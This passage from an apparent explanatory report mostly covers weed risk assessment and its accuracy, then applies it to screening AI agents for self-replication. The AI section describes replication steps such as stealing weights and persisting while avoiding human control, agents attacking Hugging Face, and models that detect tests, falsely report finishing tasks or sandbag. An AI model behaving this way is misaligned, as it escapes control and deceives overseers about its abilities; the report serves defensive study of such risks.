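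A clean record is also less reassuring if the introductions are recent. An assessor who looked up Brazilian peppertree 30 years after it reached Florida would have found little to worry about, because the plant was still in its long lag phase.

### Permitted lists and banned lists

A risk score has little effect unless the law sets a default for plants that nobody has scored. A banned list lets anyone import a species until the government has shown that it is harmful enough to ban, while a permitted list keeps the species out until an assessment has shown that the risk is low. The choice between them matters most for species with unknown effects, and it would matter equally in a system for approving AI models before release.

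Australia has used both a list of banned plants and a list of permitted ones. The Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system* recounts how the country used a banned list until the Nairn review of quarantine in 1996. The reviewers found that the list did too little to keep out new weeds, and were particularly concerned about ornamental plants for the nursery trade. In 1998 the government prohibited all plant species except those on a list of permitted seeds. A new species now has to pass the Weed Risk Assessment to get onto that list.

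The permitted list at first included 2,913 entries for whole genera (groups of related species), so an importer could bring in any species in those genera without an assessment. Riddle, Porritt and Reading (2008), in *Australia's Weed Risk Assessment system and the Permitted Seeds List*, report that in December 2006 the government finished replacing these entries with the species from each genus that were already in Australia and that no official programme was trying to eradicate or contain.

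The Department of Agriculture's *Permitted Seeds List* still exempts the entire orchid family, every variety of a listed species, and hybrids whose parents are all on the list. If a breeder produced a more vigorous variety of a permitted species, importers would therefore not need a new assessment for it.

New Zealand also puts the burden on the applicant. Its Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 covers plants, animals and microbes. A species not present in the country immediately before 29 July 1998 generally counts as new, and nobody may import or release it without approval from the Environmental Protection Authority. The authority must decline an application if the organism is likely to displace native species significantly or seriously damage natural habitats. Otherwise it weighs the benefits against the harm, and must take account of the need for caution where the science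 is uncertain. Australian assessors, by contrast, may not consider economic benefits when they judge the risk from a plant.

The injurious-wildlife provisions of the US Lacey Act allow people to import a species unless the Fish and Wildlife Service has listed it as injurious or Congress has added it by law. They cover several groups of animals, including mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, but not plants. The service has to gather evidence and consult the public before it lists a species, and imports can continue in the meantime. A Florida water agency asked it to list the Burmese python in 2006, but the ban didn't take effect until 2012, when the snakes had already been breeding in the Everglades for more than a decade.

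The United States has long used lists of banned species for plants too. In 2012 the federal list of noxious weeds had 104 entries and Hawaii's own list had 95. Chimera and Clifford estimated that people could legally import more than 99% of the world's plant species into Hawaii. The state had a working risk assessment by then, but nurseries and landscapers followed its results voluntarily.

In 2011 the US Department of Agriculture added an intermediate category called "not authorized pending pest risk analysis". If officials have evidence that a plant may be or carry a pest, they publish that evidence and invite comments. They can then stop imports before completing a full analysis, which someone who wants to import the plant can request. The category lowers the amount of evidence the government needs, but officials still have to notice the plant first, and they are unlikely to notice a species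 that nobody has studied.

### What trade law allows

A government could use plant health as an excuse to protect its farmers from foreign competition. To prevent this, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have signed the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers rules on food safety and animal and plant health. A country can choose how much protection it wants, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment.

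Article 5.7 makes an exception where there is too little scientific evidence to assess the risk properly. A government may then adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must also try to obtain the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Two disputes over Japanese fruit imports show how narrow the exception is. Japan required separate tests of its pest treatments on each variety of certain fruits. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Article 5.7 did not cover this rule, because Japan had neither sought the information it needed nor reviewed the rule in a reasonable time. In 2003 the Body rejected a similar defence of Japan's restrictions on American apples, which were meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease. Scientists had studied fire blight for many years, so there was enough evidence for an assessment, even if some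 uncertainty remained.

Australia's further-evaluation category looks much like a provisional measure, because the department holds a plant back until it has more information. But Article 5.7 requires the government to seek that information, whereas the department tells the importer what is missing and waits. The WTO has not yet ruled on whether this is enough when a plant stays in the category for years.

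International rules also prevent Australia's Department of Agriculture from banning imports of a weed that is already in the country, unless the weed is on an official noxious list or under official control. According to the department's *Reasons for the weed risk assessment system*, Australia already has close to 29,000 introduced plant species, about 3,300 of which have established in the wild. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian campaign group, points out that people can freely move such plants into new parts of the country unless states ban them.

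### Eight years of Australian decisions

EPPO reports that Australia assessed about 1,000 proposed plant imports between 1997 and 2003 and prohibited 30% of them. The Invasive Species Council credits the system with keeping out about 1,500 potential invaders since 1997. That figure doesn't measure how many weeds Australia avoided, because some of the plants it refused would probably have been harmless.

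*An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) looked for patterns in the decisions. It covered species proposed for import and species already in Australian seed and plant collections. Grasses and the saltbush family were the most likely to fail. Palms and the Flacourtiaceae, a family of mostly tropical trees and shrubs, were the most likely to pass. The result for grasses is partly due to the questionnaire, which gives every grass an extra point.

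The team also tested how many of the questions really mattered. They used a classification tree, a method that sorts cases by one question at a time. A tree with just five questions gave the same outcome as the full questionnaire for 71% of species:

- Do people spread the plant by accident?
- Does it have close relatives that are weeds?
- Is it a weed elsewhere?
- Does it tolerate or benefit from cutting, cultivation or fire?
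- Can it reproduce without seed, for example from fragments?

The tree did not first split the species by whether they were weeds elsewhere, so Weber and colleagues conclude that the system can catch plants with no history as weeds. A second tree supports this more strongly because it left out the questions that depend on human activity. It used only a plant's climate range, whether it reproduces within a year, whether it can fertilise itself, and its tolerance of cutting, cultivation or fire. It still matched the full questionnaire for 65% of species.

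In Hawaii, assessors had screened 1,278 species by May 2012 and rated 46% of them low risk, so always guessing "low risk" would have matched their result for almost half the species. If the Australian results were similarly split, four biological questions would do better than that guess but still give a different answer from the full questionnaire for about one species in three.

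## How accurate is weed risk assessment?

Weber and colleagues measured how often shorter sets of questions agreed with the full questionnaire, but a shorter set and the full questionnaire could both be wrong about the same plant. To measure accuracy, researchers score plants that reached a country long ago and compare the scores with what those plants have done since.

### Tests on plants with a known history

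The designers first tested the questionnaire on the 370 species they had used to set its cut-offs, all of them already in Australia. A panel of 12 scientists rated 139 as serious weeds, 147 as minor weeds and 84 as harmless. The questionnaire accepted none of the serious weeds and 16% of the minor ones, and it rejected 7% of the harmless plants.

The designers had set the lower cut-off to keep out every serious weed in this sample, so the first result was guaranteed. The 7% excludes harmless plants that needed further evaluation, although Australia keeps those out too. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith 1999) reanalysed the same data, counting only outright acceptances and rejections. On that basis, the questionnaire rejected about 70% of the weeds and accepted about 54% of the harmless plants.

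Smith then replaced the panel's ratings with published lists of weeds. The share of weeds rejected rose to 75%, and the share of harmless plants accepted fell to 40%. Of 134 species that appear on none of the lists, the panel considered half to be weeds, so some of the questionnaire's apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as a weed.

Researchers in other countries have since repeated the test on their own plants. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compares the results from six regions, including Hawaii and other Pacific islands. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) gives the averages that people usually quote: the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of harmless plants. In Florida, the test covered 158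 species from 52 plant families. *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) reports that the system, with the help of a secondary screen, met every accuracy level the researchers had hypothesised.

Researchers in Hawaii devised this screen for plants that need further evaluation. The screen is a short key that reuses some of the answers already collected. For a tree, for example, it uses the answers on whether the species tolerates shade or forms dense stands, and whether birds or wind carry its seeds. Gordon reports that the screen cut the share of undecided plants from 27% to 10% on average.

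Accuracy varies widely between places, which the averages don't show. Staff of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency helped to score 152 species that had been in Canada for at least 50 years. The questionnaire rejected all 50 major weeds and 43 of the 50 minor ones, but it also rejected 22 of the 52 harmless plants. Another 23 harmless plants needed further evaluation. The secondary screen accepted 18 of these, rejected one and left four undecided. It also wrongly accepted all five minor weeds that the questionnaire had left undecided.

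| Place | Plants treated as harmless | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Species that had not established in the wild | 2% |
| Australia | Species that the panel rated harmless | 7% |
| Bonin Islands, Japan | Species that were not pests | 23% |
| Canada | Species that a panel rated harmless | 44% |
| Spain | Species that survive in the wild without establishing | 50% |

The Czech, Japanese and Canadian figures include the secondary screen. The definitions of a harmless plant also differ, so the table can't show exactly how much better the questionnaire works in one country than in another.

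Accuracy can also be measured without relying on the cut-offs, as the chance that a randomly chosen weed scores higher than a randomly chosen other plant in the sample. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect questionnaire 1. For major weeds the figure is 0.99 in the Czech Republic, 0.86 in Australia and 0.85 in Canada. The questionnaire therefore ranks Canadian plants almost as well as Australian ones, although it rejects far more of the harmless plants in Canada. Plants of every kind scored higher in the Canadian test, for reasons the team could not identify. A cut-off of 10 or 14 would have separated the Canadian groups better than the standard 6, but would also have let in more weeds.

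### Which plants the questionnaire gets wrong

The harmless plants that failed in Canada include the snowdrop, the dog rose and *Mimosa pudica*, a tropical plant that is very unlikely to survive a Canadian winter. The questionnaire adds up points, so a plant with enough undesirable traits can fail even if the climate would kill it. If assessors instead multiplied a score for the likelihood of spread by a score for the harm, a likelihood near zero would keep the result low. Daehler and Virtue, in *Likelihood and consequences*, sorted the questions into these two groups to see what difference considering them separately would make.

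Accuracy also differs between plant families. In Smith's analysis with the published weed lists, the questionnaire rejected 95% of the weeds in the daisy family and 70% of the weedy grasses, but it accepted none of the harmless plants in either family. The sample contained few such plants, so the zero is not a precise estimate. The questionnaire did badly on legumes, rejecting 40% of the weeds and accepting 28% of the harmless plants. This is a practical problem because farmers often want new legumes for pasture.

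In Canada, the answers to 23 of the 49 questions had no significant link with whether a plant was a weed. A plant loses a point if the answer to "do herbicides control it well?" is yes, but plants with a "yes" there were more likely to be weeds, probably because people mainly test herbicides on known weeds.

Developers of later tools have tried to turn away fewer harmless plants. According to *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, the US Department of Agriculture adopted a different system that identifies harmless plants more accurately. Lodge and co-authors (2016) report that questionnaires and statistical models for many groups of organisms are 75% to 92% accurate.

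Another screening questionnaire did less well in a test published in July 2026. *Emerging Invasion Risks of Non-Native Urban Trees in Continental Europe* applied it to 34 city trees. It rated eight of the 15 invasive species as high risk, six as medium and one as low. Of the 19 harmless species, it rated two as high risk and 17 as medium. The chance that an invasive tree outscored a harmless one was 0.69. The 95% interval ran from just above 0.50 to 0.89, so it only narrowly excludes 0.50, the value expected by chance. The researchers had also set the high-risk threshold using the same 34 trees.

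### Flaws in the tests

Lonsdale, an ecologist who supervised Smith's thesis, thinks the published tests make screening look better than it is. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale 2010) compares these tests with the standards for evaluating medical tests and lists several flaws.

Many test samples contain too many extreme cases, such as notorious weeds and familiar garden plants, which are easier to tell apart than the ordinary species in between. Weeds also made up 77% of the Australian sample, though they are a small minority of the plants that people want to import. *Weed Risk Assessment for Aquatic Plants*, which adapted a New Zealand system for use in the United States, warns that accuracy alone can mislead because its test species may not include harmful and harmless plants in the same proportions as all introduced species.

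Assessors often already know whether a species is a weed when they score it. Smith found that four of the five people who scored the Australian species had also helped to rate them as weeds or harmless plants. The Canadian assessors also knew their country's weeds, although they left out any evidence that came from Canada. A medical trial would have different people score the test and make the diagnosis, because knowing the diagnosis can affect how someone reads an unclear result.

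Researchers may drop species that they lack the information to assess fully, but these are the plants most like the unknown species that a border agency has to judge. In the Australian sample, accepted plants had more answers on average than rejected ones, so missing answers did not generally help a plant get in. But even the group with the fewest answers averaged 23 answers out of 49 questions, and an obscure plant might have far fewer.

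A border assessor may have only observations from a plant's native range, but plants often grow differently in a new country, without their native pests and diseases. Someone testing the assessment on a well-known weed can read about how it behaved as an invader. This hindsight probably helps most with the most informative questions, which are about whether the plant is a weed elsewhere.

Related species share many traits, so ten weedy grasses do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Smith corrected for this using the plants' evolutionary tree. Weeds still scored higher than harmless plants in each of the three largest groups of flowering plants in the sample, and within the grass and daisy families. Legumes showed no clear difference. The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of species suggests, but shared ancestry does not explain the overall result.

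The last flaw is that testers may record a plant as harmless when it is a weed that has not yet begun to spread. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* used harmless species that people had grown in California for at least 30 years without any record of escape. A plant with a long lag before it spreads, such as Brazilian peppertree, would pass that check. This flaw can also make the questionnaire look worse than it is, because some of the plants recorded as harmless that it rejects may become weeds later.

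Some of these problems have little effect on the results. Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010), in *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, used the Florida data to vary several factors that differed between the published tests, such as the proportion of weeds in the sample and how much evidence assessors needed before answering a question. Overall accuracy changed relatively little. They did not resolve whether hindsight improved the scores in all the tests, which would take a trial on plants that nobody yet knows will become weeds or not.

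### Why most rejected plants would have been harmless

Even if the quoted rates are right, they are not enough to calculate the chance that a rejected plant would have become a weed, which also depends on the base rate. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune made this argument in their 1999 paper *When to ignore advice*, and Smith's thesis contains the calculations behind it.

Suppose importers propose 1,000 plants, of which 20 would become weeds. At the average rates Gordon reports, a test would reject 18 of the 20 weeds (90%) and accept 686 of the 980 harmless plants (70%). If undecided plants stay out, as they do in Australia, the test would also keep out the other 294 harmless plants. Only 18 of the 312 plants kept out, or about 6%, would have become weeds.

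The same test protects the country well. Of the 688 plants it lets in, two (0.3%) become weeds, compared with 2% if every plant were let in.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C be the average cost of a weed and B the average value of a harmless plant. Rejecting the plants that fail the test saves 18C and loses 294B, so it pays only if C is more than about 16 times B. In general, it pays if

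C / B > f (1 − p) / (s p)

where p is the base rate, s is the share of weeds that the test rejects and f is the share of harmless plants that it keeps out.

The base rate has a large effect on the answer. The table uses the same test on 1,000 plants each time.

| Base rate | Weeds kept out | Harmless plants kept out | Weeds as a share of plants kept out | Rejection pays if a weed costs more than |
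|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the tens rule) | 0.9 | 300 | 0.3% | 333 times the value of a harmless plant |
| 2% (Smith's lower estimate) | 18 | 294 | 6% | 16 times |
| 5.6% (Smith's upper estimate) | 50 | 283 | 15% | 5.6 times |
| 13% (pasture plants in northern Australia) | 117 | 261 | 31% | 2.2 times |

Smith thought that the true base rate of weeds among plants deliberately imported to Australia was between 2% and 5.6%. This range comes from assuming that 20% of the imported plants establish and that 10% to 28% of those become weeds. Smith used 20%, the top of the range in the literature, because people help imported plants to grow. Pfadenhauer and Bradley's more recent average of 17% for established plants is within the 10% to 28% range.

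The 13% comes from Lonsdale's study of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as possible pasture plants. Farmers want such plants to grow vigorously and survive grazing, which may be why so many became weeds.

Smith's own example used an accuracy of 85% for both weeds and harmless plants. At a base rate of 2%, that test keeps out 17 weeds and 147 harmless plants for every 1,000 plants assessed. It is worth using if a weed costs more than about nine times what a harmless plant is worth. This ratio is lower than 16 mainly because the test rejects half as many harmless plants.

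Lonsdale uses the base rate to explain why ecologists disagree. Some report that they can identify weeds with high accuracy, while Crawley called attempts to predict the outcome of an introduction futile. Both can be right, because a test can recognise nearly all weeds and still be wrong about most of the plants it rejects. Lonsdale also gives a biological reason for doubt. The questionnaire mostly describes the species, but an invasion depends on the environment and on chance, including how many plants arrive and where people put them.

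### How much a single score reveals

The calculation above treats all the plants kept out as equally likely to become weeds, although a plant that scores 20 points is much more likely to become one than a plant that scores two. Lonsdale cites a 2006 analysis in which Caley and colleagues, including Lonsdale and the questionnaire's designer, found that the predictions were very sensitive to the base rate and that uncertainty about the base rate made the predictions uncertain too.

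An earlier version of this work turned each score into a probability that a plant was a weed. The team did not know the true base rate of weeds, so they used a range of values with 2% as the most likely, an average of about 5% and a 1% chance of exceeding 17%. They then drew 1,000 samples from the original 370 species, with weeds in these more realistic proportions, and looked at how often plants with each score were weeds.

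The probability of being a weed was 2% for a plant that scored 1 and 6.4% for one that scored 5. It rose steeply at higher scores, which gives some support for rejecting plants that score more than 6. The 95% interval for a score of 5 ran from zero to 26%. If the probability is 6.4%, keeping the plant out is worthwhile if a weed costs more than about 15 times the value of a harmless plant. If it is 26%, the threshold is about three times. An agency that knew the exact costs could therefore still be unsure whether to admit a plant that scored 5.

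Hulme goes further in *Weed risk assessment* (2012) and questions whether the practice has much predictive value. Hulme argues that there is no objective measure of the harm weeds do, that ecosystems are too complex to predict reliably, and that experts' biases affect their scores. Better training and data would help with some of this, but Hulme thinks even an improved system might do no better than checking whether a plant has invaded elsewhere and how well the climate suits it.

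Keller, an ecologist whose unpublished results Lodge and co-authors report, tested how well those two facts predict damage by 154 species of freshwater fish that people had introduced to the continental United States. The method would have flagged 74% of the species that did major damage and 62% of those that did minor damage. It would have flagged 22% of the established species that did no damage and 16% of the species that failed to establish. It would have missed about a quarter of the species that did major damage, a larger share than the plant questionnaire misses on average, although fish and plants may not be equally easy to predict.

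Hulme would spend more on finding and managing plants after they arrive, and would plan for several possible futures rather than rely on one prediction. Weeds suit this approach because surveyors can find them fairly easily and many take a long time to start spreading. But it means accepting that some weeds will get in, so its value depends on how often agencies can remove them in time.

### Does screening pay?

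Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007) answered the base-rate argument by including screening errors in an economic model of Australia's plant imports. In *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, they accepted that screening turns away many harmless plants for every weed it stops. They modelled periods from 10 to 500 years and found that screening produced a net benefit, even though they assumed low damage from weeds and a high value for traded plants, both of which count against screening.

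An economic analysis cited in *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* suggests that the Australian system pays for itself within a decade and will save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. For animals, PR Newswire's *Economics Study Shows Risk Assessment of Potentially Invasive Animal Species Pays Off* (2011) describes a model of US reptile and amphibian imports in which screening gains about $54,000 to $150,000 per species assessed, assuming mid-range damage.

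Lodge and co-authors trace the economic benefit to two conditions. First, a harmful species costs far more than a typical traded species earns, which makes C large in the formula above. Second, an extra species adds little to total trade, because a customer who can't buy one ornamental shrub will usually buy another, so B is small. If B is close to zero, turning away 294 harmless plants to stop 18 weeds costs little.

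The assumed accuracy also matters. *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), a news report on the work of Keller and colleagues, puts the accuracy of the Australian system at nearly 90%. A test that correctly classified 90% of weeds and 90% of harmless plants would keep out 98 harmless plants instead of 294, and screening would break even if a weed cost only 5.4 times as much as a harmless plant is worth. The tests on harmless plants do not support such a high figure for most places. The model's low damage estimates may offset this, but a model that assumed 70% or less of harmless plants are accepted would be a fairer test.

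A rejection is poor evidence that a particular plant would have become a weed, as Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune argue. But rejecting the plant can still be the better decision, as Keller and colleagues argue, as long as weeds are expensive and other plants can replace it. The two groups disagree only about the size of the costs.

Screening is therefore easiest to defend for ornamental plants, which have many substitutes, and harder to defend for a new crop or a drought-tolerant pasture plant, which could be worth a great deal to farmers. But few candidates turn out to be valuable. Of Lonsdale's 463 pasture plants, fewer than 1% became useful without also causing weed problems, and 96% were of no use. Lonsdale suggested it might be easier to predict which plants will be useful and admit only those, although Smith thought this too radical for governments to accept.

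The gains and losses also fall on different people. Nurseries lose the sales of a rejected plant at once, while farmers and the public pay for a weed, often decades later. Gordon points out that accuracy rates do not show how screening would affect importers. Businesses that have to follow a policy can therefore strongly oppose it even when its net benefit is large.

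## Could AI systems be screened for their tendency to spread?

Border agencies use a plant's traits and history to predict whether it will spread, because they can't safely release it to find out. AI developers can run a model on a closed network before release and watch what it does. Existing tests mostly measure what a system can do. Full screening would also have to cover what it does when nobody has told it to spread, and what its permissions and connections allow.

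### Testing the parts of replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broad test of replication in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks. They cover four abilities that AISI thinks a model would need to copy itself across the internet:

- obtaining the weights, for example from a server with security measures
- installing a copy on a new machine, ideally one that can then do the same again
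- obtaining money or computing power, for example by opening a cloud account
- persistence, meaning keeping access to the machines and avoiding human control.

AISI tested seven leading models of the time. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, that chance is

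1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when q is only about 7%.

The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency well, and talked some simulated people into sending money. All of them failed an identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to keep copies running and to get past realistic defences around the weights. These results are old, and Claude's score in the Palisade tests has since risen from 6% to 81%.

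AISI tests each part of replication separately and concludes only that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate. A model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. If a chain has four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Zhou and Freeman saw this problem in small models.

A model that fails a test of one part of the chain may still be able to spread, because it may find a route that doesn't need that part. For example, an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, and a model that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to pay for them or pass an identity check. With a test of the whole chain, like Palisade's, testers don't have to guess which parts matter, but the test covers only the route and defences they set up. AISI names whole-chain tests with realistic security as a direction for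 future work.

RepliBench also covers only the copying of models. A model could fail every task in it and still pass a worm's text to other agents, because that requires little more than permission to write files and send messages.

### Replication in company safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they look for and how they will respond if they find them. Replication was prominent in the early versions but is now much less so.

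Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a numerical cut-off much like the weed questionnaire's. According to *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, a model crossed it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. IAPS objects that this cut-off is hard to translate into a level of risk for society. The designers of the weed questionnaire could set their cut-offs using plants with a known history, but Anthropic had nothing similar. An early-warning test used only five tasks, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, so a single task could decide the result.

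In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the cut-off with a checkpoint, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up work on safeguards, but the checkpoint does not automatically trigger stronger safeguards, as the cut-off did. Anthropic explained that replication at the levels it first considered did not call for ASL-3, its stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the weights.

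Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds, none of which concerns replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic now separates the safeguards it commits to from those it only recommends to the whole industry.

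OpenAI's first framework included replication in a category called model autonomy, and allowed OpenAI to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made replication a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting conditions for release. To become a tracked category again, replication would have to pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided it did not yet understand well enough how replication would lead to severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially for replication.

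OpenAI's definition also leaves a gap. It counts replication only if the model causes severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that spreads by breaking into computers would therefore probably come under cybersecurity, which does have binding safeguards. But a behaviour that spreads without obvious harm comes under neither category.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company dropped this threshold from the February 2025 revision.

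Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of relaxing their rules while models got better at replicating themselves. The dates only partly support this. Anthropic dropped its automatic trigger for replication in October 2024 and OpenAI reclassified replication in April 2025, both before the release of the Claude model that scored 6%. Anthropic also activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of biological and chemical risks, so dropping the replication trigger probably reduced protection only slightly at first. Anthropic's July 2026 policy is harder to explain, because it came out two months after the 81% result and still has no threshold for replication.

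In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised a revised framework. OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face the month before, and an upcoming model had shown signs of reaching OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold.

### What carries over from plant screening

When screening a plant, it is most useful to know whether it is a weed elsewhere. The closest AI counterpart is a system's record in similar deployments, along with the behaviour of earlier models in the same family. Similar permissions matter in this comparison as a similar climate does for plants, because a model that passes on instructions when it can edit its own files may not do so in an agent without write access.

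A bad record should count for more than a good one. If one model in a family has spread instructions, its successor probably can too. But a family's clean record can quickly go out of date, as Claude's improvement in nine months shows. A plant species usually changes little in that time. AI records do build up faster, because a popular model can have millions of users within weeks, while it can take decades to learn whether some trees will spread.

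The base rate is missing altogether. Ecologists can argue over whether 2% or 5.6% of imported plants become weeds because thousands of plants have a known history. Nobody has a comparable list of AI systems. Suppose an agency followed 300 independent systems and saw none of them spread a behaviour. The highest base rate p that fits this result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

and is about 1%. Even at that rate, a screen with the average accuracy of the weed questionnaire would raise about 97 false alarms for every three correct ones.

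Three hundred AI products are unlikely to be independent, though. If they all run on ten base models, and the base model decides whether a behaviour spreads, the agency has effectively observed only ten cases. The upper limit then rises from 1% to 26%. Related weeds cause the same problem in tests of the plant questionnaire, but plants have many more separate lineages than AI products do. Shared ancestry can also help, because a fault that appears in one product gives everyone who uses the same base model a warning.

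Plant assessors can put an unclear case aside until they have more facts, but AI developers face many unclear cases and have less time. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic (2026) also reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research had come to depend on more subjective judgement than it would like.

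### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a plant, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In RepliBench, some models detected that their environment was simulated and then refused the task. Others did nothing but reported that they had finished, or skipped steps that seemed ethically doubtful. Counting these runs as failures understates what the models can do.

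Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it can't guarantee a strong case against sabotage by AI, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI has a research category called sandbagging, for models that perform differently in tests and in real use. It plans either to find test methods that overcome this or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

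The effect on a screen is easy to calculate. If the screen would catch a share s of the systems that spread, but a share r of those systems recognise the test and behave well, it catches only

s × (1 − r)

If s is 90% and r is one half, the screen catches 45%. The loss would probably be worst for the most capable models, which are the best at spotting a test. A trial of the screen's accuracy might not reveal the problem if it were also run in an obvious test environment.

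More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but more dangerous if something escapes. AISI used simulated payment and cloud services where it could. The attack on Hugging Face began in a security test. Afterwards, OpenAI paused its research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed runs under stricter isolation.

Realistic conditions matter most in tests of tendency. If a prompt tells an agent to replicate, the test measures only its ability to do so. The Anthropic experiment that SecurityWeek described came closer to measuring tendency because it gave the agents competing objectives. A model may handle such a conflict more politely when the setup looks like a test than it would in ordinary use.

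Permissions don't have this weakness, because an assessor can check whether the software lets an agent edit its own instructions, however the model behaves in the test. Zha and Wang found that permissions also largely determine whether an instruction can persist and spread. A screen should therefore give permissions a lot of weight, and never lower the risk score because a model behaved well in a test.

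### A screening card for agents

A scorecard modelled on the weed questionnaire could look like the one below. The points are illustrative and untested. An unknown answer counts as yes, because a blank answer in the weed questionnaire can hide a bad trait.

Both agents are invented. The help-desk agent answers customers' questions from a fixed manual, starts every conversation afresh and replies only to the customer. Its owner has run a similar agent on the same model for a year without seeing any spread. The project agent runs on a new model, keeps notes between sessions, installs skills from a public registry and shares a folder with 40 agents, some of them at other companies.

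| Question | Points for yes or unknown | Help-desk agent | Project agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has this model spread instructions or copies in a system with similar permissions? | 3 | No: 0 | Unknown: 3 |
| Has an earlier model in the family done so? | 1 | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Can the agent write to files or a memory that it reads in later sessions? | 2 | No: 0 | Yes: 2 |
| Can it install skills or other software without a person's approval? | 2 | No: 0 | Yes: 2 |
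| Can it send messages or files to other agents without approval? | 2 | No: 0 | Yes: 2 |
| Do AI systems with other owners read what it writes? | 1 | Unknown: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Can it start work without a person's request? | 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Does it pass on a harmless marker text in repeated trials? | 3 | No, 0 of 50: 0 | Yes, 11 of 50: 3 |
| Total | 15 | 2 | 14 |

Suppose a score of up to 3 allows release, 4 to 7 requires further evaluation, and 8 or more rules out release with these permissions. The help-desk agent scores low enough to be released. It could still pass text on during a conversation, for instance to a customer's email assistant, but it would not retain the text afterwards.

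The project agent fails, but its owner can change it to lower its score, which an importer usually can't do with a plant. The score falls to 5 if people have to approve new skills and outgoing files, the agent can no longer edit what it reads in later sessions, and a repeat of the trial finds no copying. The agent then needs further evaluation, mainly because its model has no record yet. The new score holds only as long as the permissions stay the same, so changing them should require a new assessment. Without that rule, there would be a loophole similar to the one for new varieties in Australia's permitted list.

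The number of trials should depend on how many other systems an agent reaches. If no copying occurs in n trials, the true chance of copying per contact could still be as high as about 3/n. An agent with c contacts could then have a reproduction number of up to 3c/n, so showing that it is below 1 takes more than 3c trials without copying. For the help-desk agent, which writes to one customer at a time, 50 trials are more than enough. The project agent, with 40 contacts, would need more than 120. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials and in use.

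The card would not detect hidden traits that pass through training data. To screen for those, an assessor would need to know whose output the developer trained the model on and who is likely to train on the model's own output.

### Measuring the card's errors

To measure the error rates, assessors would have to score many agents before release and write down the scores. People who had not seen the scores would then record which agents later spread something. A case should count only if the copies made further copies.

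The share of harmless agents that the card wrongly flags would be fairly easy to estimate. If the true share is about 30%, testing about 80 harmless agents would give an estimate within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence. The share of spreading agents that the card catches would be much harder to estimate. If that share is 90%, the same precision would require about 35 spreading agents. If 1% of agents spread, finding that many would mean following about 3,500 independent agents.

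There is no public record of 35 such cases outside experiments, so the first tests would have to run on closed networks. Researchers could build agents on many different base models, score them with the card, then introduce a harmless marker text and measure how far it spreads. They should include agents that fail the card, because they can't check whether a failing score was wrong without running the agent.

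Incident reports might eventually supply real cases for testing a screen, but only if the reporting rules cover the relevant incidents. A June 2026 policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. The definition includes stolen weights, serious harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An instruction that spread through a thousand agents without doing much damage would not qualify, though someone testing a screen would want to know about it.

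### Who has to prove what before release

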